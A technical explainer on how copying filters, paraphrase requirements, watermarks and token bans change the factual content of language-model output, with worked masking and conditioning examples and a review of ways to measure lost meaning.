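# How copying filters, paraphrase requirements, watermarks and style rules change what language models say

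## What output constraints are and what fidelity means

An output constraint is a rule on the form or wording of a language model's output, imposed for a reason other than correctness. Companies that build chatbots and writing tools on language models often block copyrighted passages, tell the model to use its own words, add a hidden statistical mark so that software can recognise the text as machine-written, ban certain words, or fix an answer's length and layout. All of these rules remove some wordings or make them less likely. Another wording usually works just as well, but when it doesn't, the rule changes what the reader learns.

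Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a dose, and the chatbot has a leaflet that says "Take 10 mg once weekly". A copying filter forbids any run of five words that appears in the leaflet, so after the model writes "Take 10 mg once", it can't write "weekly". If its second choice is "a", the sentence can continue as "once a week", and the dose is still correct. If its second choice is "daily", the patient reads "Take 10 mg once daily", which sounds normal but prescribes seven times the dose. The filter allows both sentences because neither repeats five consecutive words from the leaflet.

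The leaflet is imaginary, but the filter is based on a real method called MemFree decoding. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested it along with several other methods. MemFree checks at each step whether the next word would complete a listed sequence. If so, it moves to the next-ranked candidate and checks again.

### How a model writes, and where a rule can act

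A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what language models memorise, writes this distribution as p(· | x), where x is the context, made up of the user's question, any documents that come with it, and whatever the model has already written. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses the probabilities to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Top-p sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, say 90%. The chosen token is added to the context and the process repeats. Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so once the model has written "Take 10 mg once", everything later has to continue that phrase.

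A rule can enter this process at four points: in training, in the prompt, during decoding, or in a check on the finished text.

Hartmann and colleagues describe training as usually having three stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of documents. They then fine-tune it on example prompts paired with the responses they want, and finally adjust it with a reward model built from people's ratings of its answers. Developers can teach the model a habit, such as declining to recite song lyrics, in either of the last two stages. They can also try unlearning, which is further training meant to leave the model as though it had never seen particular works.

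The easiest place to apply a constraint is the prompt. Most deployed models receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's question. Wei and colleagues give an example from Microsoft's Bing Chat that forbids replies that violate the copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. During decoding, software can block tokens, as MemFree does, or raise and lower their scores, as many watermarks do. Software can also check the finished text. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has an optional filter that compares each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match.

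Rules in the prompt or in training are soft constraints, which the model has a strong tendency to follow but may still break. A hard constraint makes violation impossible, which requires control over decoding or over the release of the finished text. However, it guarantees only that the output follows the rule as written. The MemFree filter blocks exact matches with listed sequences, but Wei and colleagues found that it could not completely prevent regurgitation, the reproduction of training or retrieved text word for word or nearly so. A near-copy passes the filter if at least one word in every listed sequence is changed.

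What can go wrong also depends on when the constraint is applied. A model with the rule in its prompt can begin the sentence differently ("On one day each week, take 10 mg"). A decoding filter acts partway through the sentence, so the model has to finish what it has already written using words the filter allows. A final check covers the whole text, but on its own it can only pass it, reject it or trigger another attempt.

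### Why deployers impose these rules

Copying filters keep protected text out of the output, mainly to lower the risk of a lawsuit. Paraphrase requirements let a product report what an article or book contains without copying its sentences. Watermarks let anyone with the right detector tell a model's text from other text. Rules on wording and format keep a product's output in the company's voice or make it readable by other software.

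Even a careful company has a strong copyright reason to constrain its model's output. Wei and colleagues note that developers in the United States generally face less legal risk if their models do not output text substantially similar to the training data. Licensing the training data does not remove all of that risk, because a company that licenses posts from Reddit cannot know whether those posts copy somebody's book. A model with a search tool can also fetch a protected article and repeat it without having trained on it. Developers may notice either problem only after training, when retraining is expensive and an output constraint is much easier to add.

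European Union law also gives providers reasons to constrain outputs. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and those who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing protected training content. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain, pointed out that the final version has no measure aimed at memorisation inside the model, so the focus is on what the model outputs.

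The Act's Article 50(2) separately requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) dates the transparency duties from 2 August 2026, but gives providers until 2 December 2026 to mark output from systems already on the market. Plain text cannot carry metadata as a file can, so the mark has to be in the text itself. Signatories of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore put an imperceptible watermark into free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Shorter text is exempt because current techniques often cannot mark it reliably. The first draft of the code, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), had treated very short texts as a hard case for another reason: marking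 them would reduce their quality.

### Facts and expression

Copyright law does not require a model to withhold the facts that a protected work reports. The leading American authority is the US Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), a dispute about telephone directories. State regulation required Rural, a telephone company in northwest Kansas, to publish a directory every year. When Rural refused to license its listings for Feist's directory covering 11 service areas, Feist took them anyway. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, Feist altered many of the listings but left several identical to Rural's, and two lower courts sided with Rural. The Supreme Court reversed the decision.

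Its reasoning was that copyright protects only what is original, and facts are not original because they do not originate with an author. Somebody who compiles facts may earn protection for how they choose and arrange them, but anyone can still use the facts. The summary of the ruling that Taiwan's Judicial Yuan reprints limits protection to "those components of the work that are original to the author".

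An ideal copying filter would follow the same division, changing the words and keeping every fact. Wei and colleagues built their benchmark, CoTaEval, on this idea and cite *Feist* for it. In their example, a model should not reproduce a news article verbatim, but if the article mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president, the model should still be free to report that. They separately score how closely the output resembles the protected text when the model receives the text's opening words, and whether the model can still answer questions about news articles and summarise passages from books. Unlearning usually aims to make a model behave as though it had never seen an article, so preserving the facts the article reported is not part of its goal.

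An output can also copy most of a source's wording and still omit a fact. One of the benchmark's examples starts from a news sentence about the condolences that followed Steve Jobs's death at the age of 56. The output used to illustrate regurgitation repeats most of the sentence, enough to raise copyright concerns, but leaves out his age.

Word matching is an imperfect test for copyright infringement. Hartmann and colleagues identified no obvious copyright risk in a model's memory of facts, unlike its memory of verbatim text. But they also report that a direct translation, a borrowed character or a story retold in another setting may infringe even without verbatim copying. A filter that counts matching words will let a translation through but block "Take 10 mg once weekly", which states a fact and involves almost no authorship.

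Some words have no safe substitute. A fact-bearing token is one that carries a name, number, date, identifier or other exact fact, and there is no synonym for 10 or a case number. Defined terms in contracts are similar. If a contract defines "Business Day" as a day on which banks in London are open, a summary that changes it to "working day" no longer uses the defined term, which may change a payment deadline. Most of the surrounding prose could be reworded without causing a financial loss.

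### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an output matches what it should convey. That could be the source text, the facts, or the answer the model would have given without the constraint, and these three can differ.

Suppose an article misdates *Feist* to 1992, and a user asks a model to summarize it. Without constraints, the model writes "The Court ruled in 1992." Under a paraphrase requirement, it might write "The decision dates from 1992", which is faithful to both the article and the unconstrained answer but gives the wrong year. If it instead writes "The decision dates from 1991", it gives the correct year but misreports the article. Someone writing an essay on copyright would prefer the 1991 version, but that version would hide the error from someone checking the article for mistakes.

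A summary or translation is normally judged by its fidelity to the source. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination, the field's word for plausible content without a basis in the model's training data or input. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts that material, and extrinsic hallucination adds something absent from it. If a medicine leaflet says "once weekly" and doesn't mention food, a summary that says "once daily" contradicts the leaflet, while one that says "once weekly, with food" adds to it, though the addition might be good advice. An answer to an open question with no document attached is judged against the facts.

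Comparing a model's constrained answer with its unconstrained answer helps show whether the constraint caused an error. Models make mistakes even without constraints, so if we test only constrained output, we will wrongly attribute those mistakes to the constraint. The comparison also reveals cases where a forced change of wording happens to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Because the unconstrained answer may be wrong, agreement with it is a poor goal in itself. When decoding involves random sampling, two unconstrained answers to the same question can differ, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the constraint caused the change.

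### Wrong, clumsy or missing

Loss of meaning is easy to confuse with loss of fluency. Suppose the original instruction is "Take 10 mg once weekly." Rewording it as "Of 10 mg, weekly, one taking" produces awful English but keeps the correct dose, while "Take 10 mg once daily" reads smoothly but is dangerously wrong. Automatic fluency checks often rely on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, so they will tend to score the dangerous version as better.

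Watermarked text provides direct evidence that perplexity can miss factual errors. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) computed the perplexity, under the base model, of generated tokens labelled for factual correctness. Correct and incorrect tokens overlapped substantially, including among the tokens with the lowest perplexity. A wrong number or name can fit the sentence pattern, and calculating perplexity involves no comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to report.

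Writing quality and factual fidelity need separate tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that experts reject claims that watermarking degrades AI writing. They may well be right about the writing, but that wouldn't show that watermarking preserves the facts.

Refusal has a different drawback. When Copilot's filter withholds a suggestion, the programmer gets no code from it, right or wrong. Wei and colleagues mention that OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to reject requests that may call for infringing output. Such a refusal can be a nuisance, and sometimes the request was lawful, but the user can see that something is missing and look elsewhere. The patient who reads "once daily" has no such warning. Abstention, which means declining to answer or to give a passage when no faithful wording satisfies the constraint, is therefore sometimes the best result available.

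Refusals make fidelity harder to measure. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer overstates how much meaning a constraint destroys, but leaving refusals out makes a filter that refuses most of the time look more faithful than it is. Vague answers are even harder to score. "Take 10 mg as your doctor has directed" reads well and contains nothing false, but a patient who asked the chatbot because they had forgotten what the doctor said still does not know how often to take the tablet.

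## How forbidding words changes the probabilities of everything else

When a filter stops a model from writing "weekly", the probability that "weekly" had must go to other words. The usual method is masking, in which software deletes the forbidden tokens at every step and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add up to one again. A ban can therefore turn a true sentence into a false one even when the software works as designed.

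### One step of masking

Let p(z) be the probability that the model gives to z as the next token. Add up p(z) over all the tokens that the rule still allows, and call the total α. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, named this total the feasible mass. Masking gives every forbidden token a probability of zero and every allowed token the probability

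q(z) = p(z) / α.

Suppose that after "Take 10 mg once" a model gives "weekly" a probability of 0.90, "a" 0.06 and "daily" 0.04. If a filter forbids "weekly", the remaining probabilities total 0.10, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "a" to 0.60 and "daily" to 0.40. The odds between these two words stay at three to two, but the model now writes "daily", the dangerous dose, in 40% of answers instead of 4%.

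KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p. It is the average, over tokens drawn from q, of log(q(z)/p(z)). For every allowed token that ratio is 1/α, so the average is simply

KL(q || p) = log(1/α).

Measured in nats (natural logarithms), the divergence from p is 0.01 when the feasible mass is 0.99 and 2.30 when it is 0.10. Reddy and colleagues also point out that no other distribution over the allowed tokens is closer to p by this measure, so at a single step, masking enforces a hard constraint with the smallest possible change to p.

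The divergence between the texts that the masked model writes and those that the free model writes equals the expected sum of log(1/α) over all the steps, where α is the feasible mass at each step. Ten steps with a feasible mass of 0.5 add 6.93 nats, about as much as one step with a feasible mass of 0.001. The sum is an expectation because α depends on the words already written, so the ban may remove much of the probability in one answer and almost none in another.

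### A cost that ignores meaning

In a sentence about *Feist*, the telephone directory case, a model has written "The Court" and gives "ruled" a probability of 0.90 and "decided" 0.10. Banning "ruled" changes the distribution by 2.30 nats but makes no difference that a reader would care about. In another sentence about the case, the model has written "The Court ruled in" and gives "1991" a probability of 0.90 and "1992" 0.10. Banning "1991" also changes the distribution by 2.30 nats, but it makes every answer give the wrong year. The two amounts are equal because the formula contains only α, which is the same in both sentences.

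A large change in probability can be harmless. If a program needs its answer in JSON, a format for passing data between pieces of software, the text must start with a curly bracket. A model that would usually begin with "The answer is" may give that bracket a probability of 0.001. Forcing the bracket raises its log probability by 6.91 nats, but the bracket carries no information about the answer.

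Reddy and colleagues show that a constraint cannot lower a model's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. For 2.30 nats, this limit is 1.07, which is more than any score can fall, so we can't use it to tell whether banning "ruled" or "1991" did any harm. That requires comparing what the sentences mean.

### Banning "New York"

The bans discussed so far apply to a single token. Banning a phrase creates a second problem. Suppose someone bans "New York", and a model is completing the sentence "She moved to" about a person who did move to New York. Without the ban, the model writes "New" with probability 0.8 and "the city", treated here as one token, with probability 0.2. After "New", it writes "York" with probability 0.95 and "Haven" with probability 0.05.

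| Ending | No ban | Masking step by step | Conditioning on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| New Haven | 4% | 80% | 17% |
| the city | 20% | 20% | 83% |
| KL cost | none | 2.40 nats | 1.43 nats |

The mask removes nothing at the first step, because a text that begins with "New" can still end in an allowed way. The feasible mass is therefore 1, and its negative log is 0. In the 80% of texts that begin with "New", the mask removes "York" at the second step, which leaves a feasible mass of 0.05 and gives "Haven" all the probability. The negative log of 0.05 is log(20), or 3.00 nats, which comes to 2.40 nats when weighted by the 80% of texts affected.

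Conditioning starts from the three complete texts instead. It deletes "New York" and scales up the other two by the same factor. Together they had a probability of 0.24, so "New Haven" gets 0.04/0.24, or 17%, and "the city" gets 0.20/0.24, or 83%. The formula for the divergence from the original distribution is the same as for the single step, with whole texts in place of tokens, and gives log(1/0.24), or 1.43 nats. Any method that never writes "New York" must diverge by at least that much. The other 0.97 nats come from blocking "York" only after "New" has been written.

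The mask acts only after the model has chosen "New". Since 19 in 20 texts that begin with "New" would have continued with "York", banning "New York" makes "New" a bad way to start. Conditioning accounts for this at the first word and cuts the probability of "New" from 80% to 17%. Masking leaves it at 80% and assigns all of that probability to "New Haven", the only remaining continuation. It would do the same if "Haven" had a probability of one in a million. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it picks "New" and then "Haven", producing the false sentence every time, even though "the city" is the most likely text that the ban permits.

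vLLM, a program for running language models, has a setting for banning words. According to its documentation, the setting blocks only the last token of a listed sequence, and only when that token would complete the sequence. If "New" and "York" are separate tokens, a ban on "New York" blocks "York" only when it follows "New".

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same fault with an imaginary model that writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. Banning AA should leave the other three at one third each, but masking moves AA's entire quarter onto AB, which then makes up half of all texts. The paper also simulates a three-letter version. When AAA and CCC were banned, which have no letters in common, masking ended up 0.0155 nats away from the conditioned distribution. The gap rose to 0.0429 nats when the banned texts were AAA and AAC, because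 they share their first two letters and masking moves the probability of both onto the few remaining texts that start the same way.

Reddy and colleagues give a formula that covers all of these cases. Under masking, the probability of a permitted text is its original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses along its path. "The city" has no banned words along its path, so it stays at 0.20, while "New Haven" goes from 0.04 to 0.04/0.05, or 0.80. At least in comparison with conditioning, the texts that gain most are therefore those with the smallest product of feasible masses. In their prose, Reddy and colleagues describe the opposite tendency, with masked decoding drifting toward openings that are easy to keep valid.

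### Why software does not simply condition

Conditioning preserves the relative odds that the model gave any two permitted texts, which is the goal of *AdapTrack* (2025). "The city" was five times as likely as "New Haven" before the ban and remains so under conditioning, whereas masking makes "New Haven" four times as likely as "the city".

The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes as drawing complete outputs and throwing away those that break the rule. In the New York example, this takes about four drafts on average, but long texts can take far more. Melcer and colleagues calculate that if each token has a probability e of breaking the rule, a text of d tokens needs 1/(1 − e)^d drafts on average. With an error rate of 1%, that is seven or eight drafts for 200 tokens and about 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

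The classic statement of the gap comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied formal grammars, exact rules for what counts as a valid string, such as the rules of a programming language. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1, the model Mixtral-8x7B complied about 90% of the time. The paper then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1. Eight of these 17 strings end with a 1, but under masking the model produced one of them only 30% of the time. It often began with 0, which the grammar allowed, and after that the mask permitted only 00000.

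Park and colleagues also give the exact correction, which multiplies each candidate token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would finish with a valid text. They call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the New York example, "New" has a 5% chance of a valid ending and "the city" has a 100% chance. The products are 0.04 and 0.20, which give the 17% and 83% in the table when scaled to sum to 1. Masking can be seen as the same procedure with a crude estimate that treats every chance above zero as 1.

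A mask that looks further ahead does not necessarily help. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) defines one that removes any token from which the model cannot reach a valid ending within its remaining tokens. This prevents dead ends, but the problem with "New" is that its only legal ending, "Haven", is unlikely. The mask would still allow "New" because "New Haven" is short and legal.

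*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. It also shows that the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions at one step cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio of the highest chance to the lowest. For "the city" and "New", the chances are 1 and 0.05, so the limit is 3.00 nats, and the actual divergence is 0.97 nats. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same condition for agreement in the faster decoders that commercial systems often use, in which a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them.

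The size of the gap depends heavily on the rule. Nie and colleagues measured it as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. It runs from 0 to 1, and for "New York" it is 0.63. The distance was small with simple, permissive patterns. For the model Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 with JSON formats that allowed between 3 and 24 different strings, and reached 0.996 with strings of balanced brackets, which the model completes correctly only about once in ten million tries without a mask. The tests used tiny artificial languages because the right answer can be computed for them. They show that the distortion can be nearly total, but provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary prose.

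For most rules, nobody can compute the correction exactly. Nie and colleagues proved that computing it for grammars in general is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution, and *GrammarRL* (2026) calls exact conditioning "generally impractical" for models that write one token at a time. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) approximated the correction by training a small add-on to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. On average, this reduced the divergence from conditioning to between a fifth and a quarter of the divergence under masking.

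### How a ban distorts meaning

A ban can introduce an error by replacing a single exact word with a similar one. Words that state facts are especially vulnerable because their closest alternatives are often wrong. The words that a model ranks just below the right year, for example, are mostly other years, since they fit the sentence equally well. Conditioning does not prevent errors if every permitted text is wrong. If the model's only alternatives to "New York" had been "New Haven" and "Boston", conditioning would have divided the answers between two false cities in proportion to their original probabilities.

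The start of a word or phrase can also leave a model with only bad ways to finish it, as "New" does. Melcer and colleagues found many examples when they asked Mistral-7B to write without a given vowel. Told to explain how to tie a tie without the letter I, the masked model produced a "necktube" and measurements in "unches". It had evidently begun on "necktie" and "inches", or something close to them, and had to finish with the letters still allowed. Its history of artificial intelligence without the letter A credits a pioneer called "W. Ross Quilp", probably the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, whose surname begins with the forbidden letter. Readers who have never heard of Ashby could take Quilp for a real person, though they would easily spot "necktube" as a mistake.

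Most of the harm in the same experiment seems to have come from the model being unable to revise words it had already written, even though a letter ban is about as severe as a wording rule gets. Four AI researchers, who did not know which method had produced which text, rated the answers from 1 to 5. Ordinary masking scored 3.56, a method that backs up and rewrites earlier words when it hits the ban scored 4.52, and the model without any ban scored 4.68. The raters judged quality without checking facts, and each rated only 25 texts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The backtracking method also lost some detail. In the excerpt that Melcer and colleagues show, its history of AI mentions "pioneering minds" without naming any of them.

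Finally, a changed word becomes part of the context and shifts the predictions that follow, an effect called prefix drift. If a ban on "New York" forces a model to write "She moved to New Haven", the model is then likely to mention Yale, and the ban doesn't prevent this. Even a substitute that isn't false, such as a synonym or a word that a watermark favours, can change what the rest of the paragraph says. Researchers have measured this in watermarked text.

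Reddy and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and to answer with a JSON object containing a single field. The correct answer is 14, but the masked model answered 27, a token to which it had given a probability of 0.46. They blame the forced formatting tokens at the start of the output, where the permitted tokens had a combined probability close to zero. They may be right, but the lack of room for working could also explain the error, since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step in the calculation. Resolving the wider dispute over whether format rules make models less accurate depends partly on separating these two effects.

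### When forbidding words does no harm

These effects don't occur when the model already considers many equivalents of the forbidden wording likely. If "ruled", "decided", "held" and "found" all lead to the same kind of sentence, banning one of them leaves a high feasible mass, doesn't force an awkward ending and is unlikely to change later predictions much. Even a low feasible mass is harmless if all the remaining wordings mean the same thing, as the ban on "ruled" showed.

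High feasible mass gives a firmer guarantee because it limits the share of answers that masking can change. Masking gives exactly the same probabilities as letting the model draw each token freely and, whenever the token is forbidden, drawing again from the allowed ones. Under that procedure, a text changes only if the model would otherwise have used a forbidden token. If that happens in 1% of answers, masking can change at most 1% of answers, though it may change those badly. In the New York example the figure is 76%, and the ban changes all of those texts.

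Melcer and colleagues ran almost exactly this kind of test. They had two versions of the code-writing model StarCoder2 solve programming tasks while software blocked calls to functions that do not exist. Unlike a copying filter or a style rule, their rule was meant to make the code more correct, but the decoder works in the same way. All the methods used the same random seed, so the programs differed only after the software had blocked something. With five attempts at each task, the larger model's output differed on about a fifth of the tasks, and on those tasks in an average of 1.5 attempts out of five. Across the whole benchmark, the share of correct programs was practically the same with blocking (30.8%) as without it (30.6%).

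A filter for copied passages tends to leave less feasible mass (the total probability of the allowed words) because it acts when the model is reciting, and the model is then usually almost certain of the next word.

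## How loss of meaning is measured

A comparison of a model's answers with and without a constraint is fairly easy to set up, but the answers are harder to score because the common scoring tools are sensitive to wording, which output constraints change.

### The paired design

In a paired design, a tester runs the same model twice on the same prompts, with the same decoding settings but with the constraint on in only one run. The tester then looks for prompts that the model answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* tested watermarks this way on 1,000 questions, split equally among numbers, dates, identifiers and descriptive facts. Every question came with a paragraph that contained the answer, so the model did not have to recall it.

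The net factual accuracy decrease is the share of all pairs that turn from right to wrong under the constraint, minus the share that turn from wrong to right. Suppose that of 1,000 pairs, 150 turn from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. The net decrease is

(150 − 21) / 1,000 = 12.9%.

Subtracting one run's accuracy from the other's gives the same net decrease, but it hides how many answers turned wrong and how many turned right, which matters because one user's gain does not make up for another's loss. A net decrease of 12.9% could also come from 329 answers turning wrong and 200 turning right, which would mean that more than half of all the marks had changed. One watermark in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* had a net decrease of only 3.6%, but it turned 7.1% of answers wrong and 3.5% right.

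Random sampling alone can change whether a model's answer is correct. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled an unmodified model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. On nine of them, one sample was right and the other wrong. Kaplan was studying ways to make models cheaper to run, but the same design works for watermarks. Using the same random seed for both runs helps only until the first word that differs, because the runs then draw from different distributions.

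*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* therefore goes too far in defining every right-to-wrong pair as a hallucination that the watermark induced or amplified. Some answers change by chance, which inflates both the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right counts, although these changes cancel out on average in the net figure. Running the unconstrained model a second time shows how many answers change by chance. If its two runs differ on 15 answers in each direction, most of the 150 changes in the invented example come from the constraint.

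A result should also state how strong the constraint was. For a copying filter, strength is the length and number of the banned sequences. For a watermark, it is detectability, the share of watermarked texts that a detector finds while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked texts. For a soft constraint, it is how often the model's output complies.

### Ways to mark an answer

| Instrument | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it tends to miss |
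|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The answer and a list of required names and numbers | Found or not found | A correct value attached to the wrong thing; a negation |
| Word overlap (F1) | The answer and a reference answer | A score from 0 to 1 | One wrong word among many shared ones |
| Claim-by-claim checking (FActScore) | The answer and a trusted source | The share of claims that the source supports | Omissions; conditions lost in splitting |
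| Entailment | The source and the answer | How strongly the first implies the second | Omissions |
| Embedding similarity | Two texts | A similarity score, usually between 0 and 1 | Negations, quantities, "must" turned into "should" |
| Model judge | The question, the answer, a rubric and ideally a reference | A rating | Small, plausible errors |
| Human readers | The same as for a judge | A rating or a mark | Anything they don't check against the source |

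Exact matching works best for tokens that carry facts. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* used it for numbers, dates and identifiers, after allowing for differences such as date formats, and had people check a sample of the results. In one of its examples, a watermarked answer changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson" but kept the citation number. A program that only checks whether an answer contains "Doe v. Smith" would mark this one correct. It would also accept "Do not take 10 mg once weekly" because the sentence contains the correct dose.

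The F1 score combines two shares. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference answer, so it can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "once weekly", the dangerous answer "once daily" shares one word of two and scores 0.5, while the correct answer "every seven days" scores 0. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) used F1 to score how well models recall facts from 16 novels. F1 is reasonable there because the prompt asks for a short phrase and the reference answers average 2.6 words, which leaves little room for rewording.

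Word overlap is a poor measure of whether longer text has kept its meaning. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example that, when the original is "The cat sat on a mat", overlap measures typically score "The mat sat on a cat" higher than "My cat sat on a rug". A paraphrase requirement makes this problem worse because the model has to change the words, which lowers the overlap score even when the model keeps every fact.

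FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks facts rather than comparing words directly. As *OpenFActScore* (2025) describes it, the method splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks each against a source. The score is the share of facts the source supports. All facts count equally, so a leaflet summary with nine correct facts and one wrong dose scores 90%. Omissions do not lower the score. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by saying ten times that Biden is a human. A constraint that makes a model vaguer may therefore raise its FActScore.

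Splitting text into facts can itself lose meaning. In an example from *FactEHR* (2024), a study of clinical notes, a note records that fluid around a patient's left lung had increased since the last scan, but the list of facts states only that there is fluid. *MedScore* (2025) found that FActScore's method drops conditions from medical advice, and *CREDENCE* (2026) found that this style of splitting often weakens modality, the difference between "may" and "must". If a constraint removes a condition that splitting also drops, the original and constrained answers can produce identical lists and scores. Splitting too little can let multi-part claims pass on evidence for only one part, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found.

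Entailment models take a source and a statement and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "Take 10 mg once weekly with water" implies "Take it with water", so a summary that omits the dose passes. Checking whether the summary implies the source exposes the omission. These models can still miss changes that other measures detect. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues, 2025) applied several measures to the same watermarked medical text. Under one watermark, the score from AlignScore, a consistency checker, rose slightly on question answering, from 0.264 to 0.273. Scores from a GPT-4o judge that rated coherence, relevance and accuracy fell by 3% to 37% across the watermarks and tasks.

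### How a reversed sentence can score 0.96

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists is used to measure how similar the texts are. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working safety check that used this measure and was meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of 56 meaning-breaking edits. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. The two sentences had a similarity of 0.96, and the check was set to flag only scores below 0.60.

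A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check, because the scores for harmful edits and faithful rewrites overlapped almost completely. The harmful edits scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. According to Frias, this happens because reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In the study's texts, vocabulary overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. The similarity score mostly reflected this overlap. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed.

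Embeddings do capture some meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. However, the test sets were small, and word overlap isn't matched this way in real text. Other studies have also found that embeddings can rate statements with opposite meanings as similar. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" using three embedding models and measured similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96.

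*When Less is More* (2026) shows that a similarity score can barely change while factual accuracy falls. In this study, one model compressed a passage into a few vectors and another reconstructed it. When the compressor's size increased from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the reconstructions' BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings, rose from 0.997 to 0.998. But accuracy on questions about details such as who did what to whom fell from 83% to 69%, with errors like changing "Alice hit Bob" to "Bob hit Alice".

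Perplexity doesn't compare a text with its source. The answer that named "Doe v. Smithson" had a perplexity of 3.31, against 4.17 for the correct one, so by this measure the watermark improved the text. Kaplan found one response stuck in a loop that had a lower perplexity than the normal response it replaced, because repetition is easy to predict. Kaplan also reports an earlier experiment in which the model's confidence was almost the same for digits and punctuation. But swapping a digit for a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for swapping a punctuation mark.

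Making text more fluent does not fully restore its factual accuracy, either. When *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* combined one watermark with DoLa, a decoding method meant to improve factuality, perplexity fell from 12.98 to 2.84, but the net decrease in factual accuracy shrank only from 12.9% to 9.6%.

### Judges and human readers

The evidence on model judges conflicts. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers to 100 questions and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In an answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 became 5 August 1776, then 5 August 1781, and in the last version the colonies had escaped Spanish rule. A perfect scoring method would give steadily lower scores as the errors increased, for a correlation of −1. The correlations were between −0.62 and −0.74 for six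 open models acting as judges, and between −0.82 and −0.87 for methods that split answers into claims.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It compared how scores responded to factual corrections and to harmless rewording, and only a prompted ChatGPT judge consistently distinguished the two. The results are compatible because Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether a score falls when facts change, but acknowledge that they did not test whether it stays the same when only the wording changes. A metric for studying output constraints needs both properties. I would put more weight on the second than most metric studies do, because nearly every answer in the constrained run will have different wording.

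Newer judges may also be better. Kaplan used Claude Sonnet 5 to rate answers on a seven-point scale, and it never gave a wrong answer a 6 or a 7 on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Scores changed far less when the judge rated the same text again than when a new answer was sampled, so more prompts would have made the results more precise, but a better judge would hardly have helped. However, a capable judge can work out the answers to such problems itself, while it would need the leaflet to check a patient's dose.

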